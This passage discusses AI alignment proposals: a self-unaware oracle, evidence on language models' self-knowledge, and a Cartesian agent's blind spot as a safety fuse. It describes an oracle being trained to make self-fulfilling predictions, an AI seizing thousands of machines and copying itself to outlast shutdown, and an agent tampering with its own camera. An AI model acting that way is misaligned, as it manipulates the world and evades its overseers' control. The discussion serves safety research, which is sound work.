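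A commenter accepted that an oracle of this kind would probably be safe but thought that nobody knew how to build one. Knowing that it affects the world helps a system predict the world, so it may discover this on its own. Byrnes had given three examples of systems that would stay ignorant of themselves: Solomonoff induction, a future descendant of the language model GPT-2, and an algorithm like the human cortex. The commenter expected the last two to become aware of themselves, and said the third sounded like a description of people. Byrnes then withdrew the first example too, because Solomonoff induction selects a program to make its predictions, and it isn't obvious that this program would be ignorant of itself.

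Evidence from language models partly supports the commenter. Laine and colleagues tested some models that had not been trained as assistants, which are close to the pure predictors Byrnes had in mind, and these also beat chance. This is weak evidence, since a model can answer some questions about language models without thinking of itself as one. Betley and colleagues' result is a bigger problem for the proposal, because it suggests that developers can't keep a model ignorant of a fact about itself just by never stating it.

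Another commenter under *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* doubted that anyone could clean the data. He had worked for a company that removed personal details from its records well enough to satisfy the law, and later found it could still narrow any customer down to about three people. Byrnes answered that to learn that its outputs have effects, the oracle needs to know both what it is doing and what happens afterwards. He would block only its knowledge of what it is doing, and would not try to hide the world from it.

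An AI that never learns it is a physical thing may still be unsafe. The same commenter gave the example of evolution, which has no concept of itself but still produces creatures that protect themselves. Training can similarly select for outputs because of their effects on the world. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* warns that scoring an oracle on the accuracy of its predictions gives it an incentive to choose answers that make the world more predictable.

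Suppose an oracle publishes forecasts about banks. Its predictions that a bank will survive are right 80 per cent of the time (the figures here are invented), but its predictions of failure are right 95 per cent of the time, because customers respond by withdrawing their money. If the developers keep training it on these outcomes, it will predict more failures and cause more. This can happen even if the oracle doesn't know that it is a machine or that anybody reads its forecasts. Byrnes's plan avoids this only if the oracle never trains on the results of its own answers.

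### A blind spot as a fuse

A commenter under Bensinger's *Bridge Collapse* suggested that the Cartesian agent's mistake could serve as a safeguard. An ambitious AI that wants more computing power might disable itself by reprogramming a powerful computer nearby, realizing too late that it was running on that computer. People could also ask such an AI to design a better version of itself, switch it off, and check the design before building it. Switching it off should be easier if the AI doesn't understand what that means.

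The fuse protects people only if the AI's own computer is among the first that it attacks. Suppose the AI can reach ten thousand machines, one of which runs it, and takes them over in random order. On average, it will control about five thousand others before it destroys itself. If it has copied its program to any of them, destroying its own computer won't stop it. Harmless work can also trigger the fuse, since a robot that cleans up old hardware could wreck itself just as easily.

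Bensinger replied that a Cartesian AI might be unable to help redesign itself, for the same reason that it would not understand upgrades. He was also reluctant to rely on the blind spot for safety, because he did not understand a Cartesian agent's mistakes well enough to predict them.

Bensinger's example was an AI that wants paperclips to exist and can tamper with its own camera. A thoroughly dualistic agent might not recognise the camera as part of itself, so it might tamper with it even though false pictures of paperclips are not paperclips. It could take the sudden appearance of billions of paperclips as proof that it had found a godlike way of editing reality, and devote itself to manipulating the camera. Bensinger thought that working out which patches would make such an agent safe without making it useless could take so long that its designers might have built a naturalized one in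 the same time.
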